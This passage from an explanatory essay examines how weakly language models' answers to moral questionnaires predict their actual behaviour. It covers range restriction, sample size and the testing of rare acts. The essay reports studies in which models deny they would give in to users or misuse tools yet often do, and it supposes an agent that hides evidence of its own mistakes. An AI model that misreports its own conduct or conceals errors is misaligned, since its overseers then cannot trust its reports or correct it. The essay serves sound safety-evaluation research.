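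Matching the question to the act improved prediction for models, but less than it does for people. In the human experiments, it raised the correlation from .13 to .54. The human figures measure how well answers predict which people will act, and the model figures how well a model's answers predict the situations in which it will act, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The typical correlation from the exact questions was only about a quarter of the highest that the noise in the data allowed, so noise isn't the main reason the models' figures are low.

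Prediction was weaker on the agentic tests, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young would expect. When the models saw the exact questions, the correlations were .26 to .43 on four tests made up of written exchanges, .11 and .22 on two tests of whether agents follow their operator's policies, and .18 on a test of serious misconduct by agents. The models saw only the opening state of each agentic task, so part of the gap reflects how hard it is to forecast a long interaction.

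The lower rows of the table are more damaging, because a model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves did at least as well. This suggests that a model's answers carry some information about how AI systems tend to behave but very little about how that model differs from the others. Larger models didn't do detectably better. So the knowledge that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubted seems to be mostly missing, even in tests without a scaffold.

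### Reasons to expect more

Researchers can question a model thousands of times and put it in the same situation as often as they like. It doesn't get tired, and it doesn't remember its earlier answers unless someone includes them in the conversation. In the earlier example, the correlation between a trait and the tendency to act on it was .6, but noise reduced the observed correlation to .24. With enough repetition, a researcher could raise the reliability of both a model's answers and its observed behavior to .95, and the expected correlation would be .57.

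A weak correlation between answers and behavior counts more heavily against a questionnaire when it is given to a model than to a person, because averaging a model's answers over many repetitions rules out noise in the answers as the explanation. Contreras asked each of 25 models every question 30 times, and the resulting scores had reliabilities of .93 or more. Their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behavior was still .09. People rated caution more reliably than any other trait, yet models' descriptions of their own caution correlated with those ratings at -.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

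Asking a model the same question 30 times averages out the randomness in its replies, but not the effect of the question's wording, which is the same each time.

Even so, models' answers aren't random, and their preferences sometimes show in what they do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between pairs of outcomes. Rankings based on some of these choices correctly predicted 94% of the rest, where guessing would get half. The paper still reports a gap between the rankings and the models' behavior. In *Value Leakage* (2026), though, how long models persisted in an agentic task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

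### Models that hardly differ

Someone choosing between models wants to know whether the one with the better score will behave better. This is hard to test because models resemble one another so closely. In the study by Huang and colleagues, for example, their value profiles on the dilemmas were almost identical. The result is range restriction, and a standard formula gives its effect on a correlation:

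restricted r = (r × u) / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in a group with the full range of scores, and u is the spread of scores (their standard deviation) in the narrower group, as a fraction of the full spread. Suppose that a questionnaire correlates at .4 with some behavior among people, and that models' scores have only 30% of the spread of people's scores. Then

restricted r = (.4 × .3) / √(1 − .16 + .16 × .09) = .12 / .924 ≈ .13

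The questionnaire is no worse in the second group, because an extra point on the scale still goes with the same change in behavior, and other influences on behavior vary as much as before. But the scores cover a much narrower range, so the other influences account for nearly all the differences in behavior. The formula assumes that the relation between score and behavior is linear and that the other influences vary equally at every score.

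Researchers can apply the formula in reverse and report a correlation of .4 instead of .13. The corrected figure describes a hypothetical set of models that differ as much as people do. For a company choosing between ten real models, the relevant correlation is still .13.

Prediction is also hard to measure when a model's behavior barely varies. Blandfort and Pawar had to leave out some combinations of models and tests because the model did almost the same thing in every situation. Reblitz-Richardson excluded 38 of the 208 scenarios in one part of the study because OLMo-3 hardly ever chose the wrong option.

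### Too few models

Even without range restriction, there are too few models to measure a weak correlation well. To find the uncertainty, statisticians convert r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of cases. For r = .3 across ten models, z is .31 and its standard error is .38. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from -.43 to 1.05, which converts back to correlations from -.41 to .78. A study of ten models that finds r = .3 is compatible with a questionnaire that points the wrong way and with one that predicts better than almost any in psychology.

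The same approach shows how many models a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% level:

| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| .13 | about 460 |
| .20 | about 195 |
| .30 | about 85 |
| .54 | about 25 |

Contreras studied 25 models, an unusually large sample for this field. That would be enough to detect a link as strong as the one between matched attitudes and behavior in people, but it is far too few to detect the weaker links that moral questionnaires usually have with behavior. His strongest single result, for verbosity, was r = .40, with an interval from -.18 to .70.

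The table is also optimistic because it assumes the models are independent, and many aren't. Tulu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 started from the same trained network, and the 25 models in Contreras's study came from 17 developers. Ten models from three companies provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones would.

### Comparing scenarios within one model

Because there are few models to compare, a researcher can compare situations instead. The researcher asks one model about 500 scenarios, observes it in all 500, and calculates the correlation across them. If r is .3, the 95% interval runs from about .22 to .38. The correlation can show whether a model's answers help identify the situations in which it is likely to misbehave, which helps a developer decide where to add safeguards.

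It can't show which of two models behaves better. In this invented example, two models predict how often they will lie in three situations, and a researcher then measures how often they actually lie.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A predicts | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Model A lies | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Model B predicts | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Model B lies | 1% | 2% | 3% |

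The correlation across situations is 1 for both models, but anyone who used the predictions to choose the more honest model would pick A, which lies 20 times as often as B.

A model's answers may also correlate well with its behavior across situations without reflecting anything specific to that model. Some situations make misbehavior more likely in every model, and a model can identify them from general knowledge, which seems to be what happened in Blandfort and Pawar's study. Researchers can check by asking the model the same question about AI agents in general. If those answers predict its behavior equally well, its answers about itself show no sign of self-knowledge, though they may still be useful.

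### What follows from the human baseline

Moral answers predict behavior weakly in both people and language models. The human figures partly excuse the weak link in models. They show that it isn't evidence that a model is deceptive or hypocritical, because unclear questions and noisy measurements produce weak links in sincere people too.

That excuse doesn't justify relying on the answers, however. Psychologists stopped trusting general scales to forecast single acts because the scales predicted them weakly, and employers can also rely on references, probation periods and the law when hiring people. Mistakes have different consequences too, because a company that chooses one model puts the same tendencies into every conversation, so a wrong choice doesn't average out as an insurer's errors do.

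The human figures are more useful as a reason for caution about a model's answers, though the answers still have some value. On the evidence so far, it seems reasonable to expect a correlation of 0 to .2 between models' general moral scores and their conduct. Answers to questions about specific situations, asked in a separate conversation, might correlate at .2 to .4 with conduct in written exchanges and at .1 to .2 with conduct as agents. These are rough judgments from a few studies, and new models could change them.

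The finding that people's refusals are more informative than their promises doesn't seem to transfer to language models at all. Blandfort and Pawar found that models almost uniformly denied that they would give in to a user or misuse a tool, even in situations where they often did. They advise against taking any reassurance from a model's "I would not".

Correlation is the wrong measure for rare harmful acts, whatever its size. Suppose an agent deletes evidence of its own mistakes once in every 1,000 tasks but says it would never do this. Its answer is correct for 999 of those tasks, but it doesn't help anyone prevent the deletion in the remaining one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that a model could forecast such an act only by considering every situation that fits a short description, including the few in which the model goes badly wrong.

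They conclude that researchers have to test agents in realistic situations. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that this is necessary but not easy. They also tried to predict models' behavior on each test by observing them in newly invented situations that resembled it. The correlation was .56 for the test of serious misconduct by agents, but only .14 on average, lower than for showing the model the exact questions and asking. Observing a model in the wrong situations may therefore predict its behavior no better than asking it.

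Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also suggest checking a safety test without hundreds of models, by training some models to have a harmful tendency and seeing whether the test detects them. This would also solve range restriction, because the trained models differ widely from ordinary ones. But it has the same weakness as studies that compare young offenders with other adolescents. A test that picks out extreme cases may still fail to rank the ordinary models that companies choose between.

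Testing a model directly takes many runs when the behavior is rare. If an agent does something in one of every 1,000 tasks on average, it has about a 90% chance of not doing it in 100 test runs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 runs without a case, in situations close to the ones the agent will meet.
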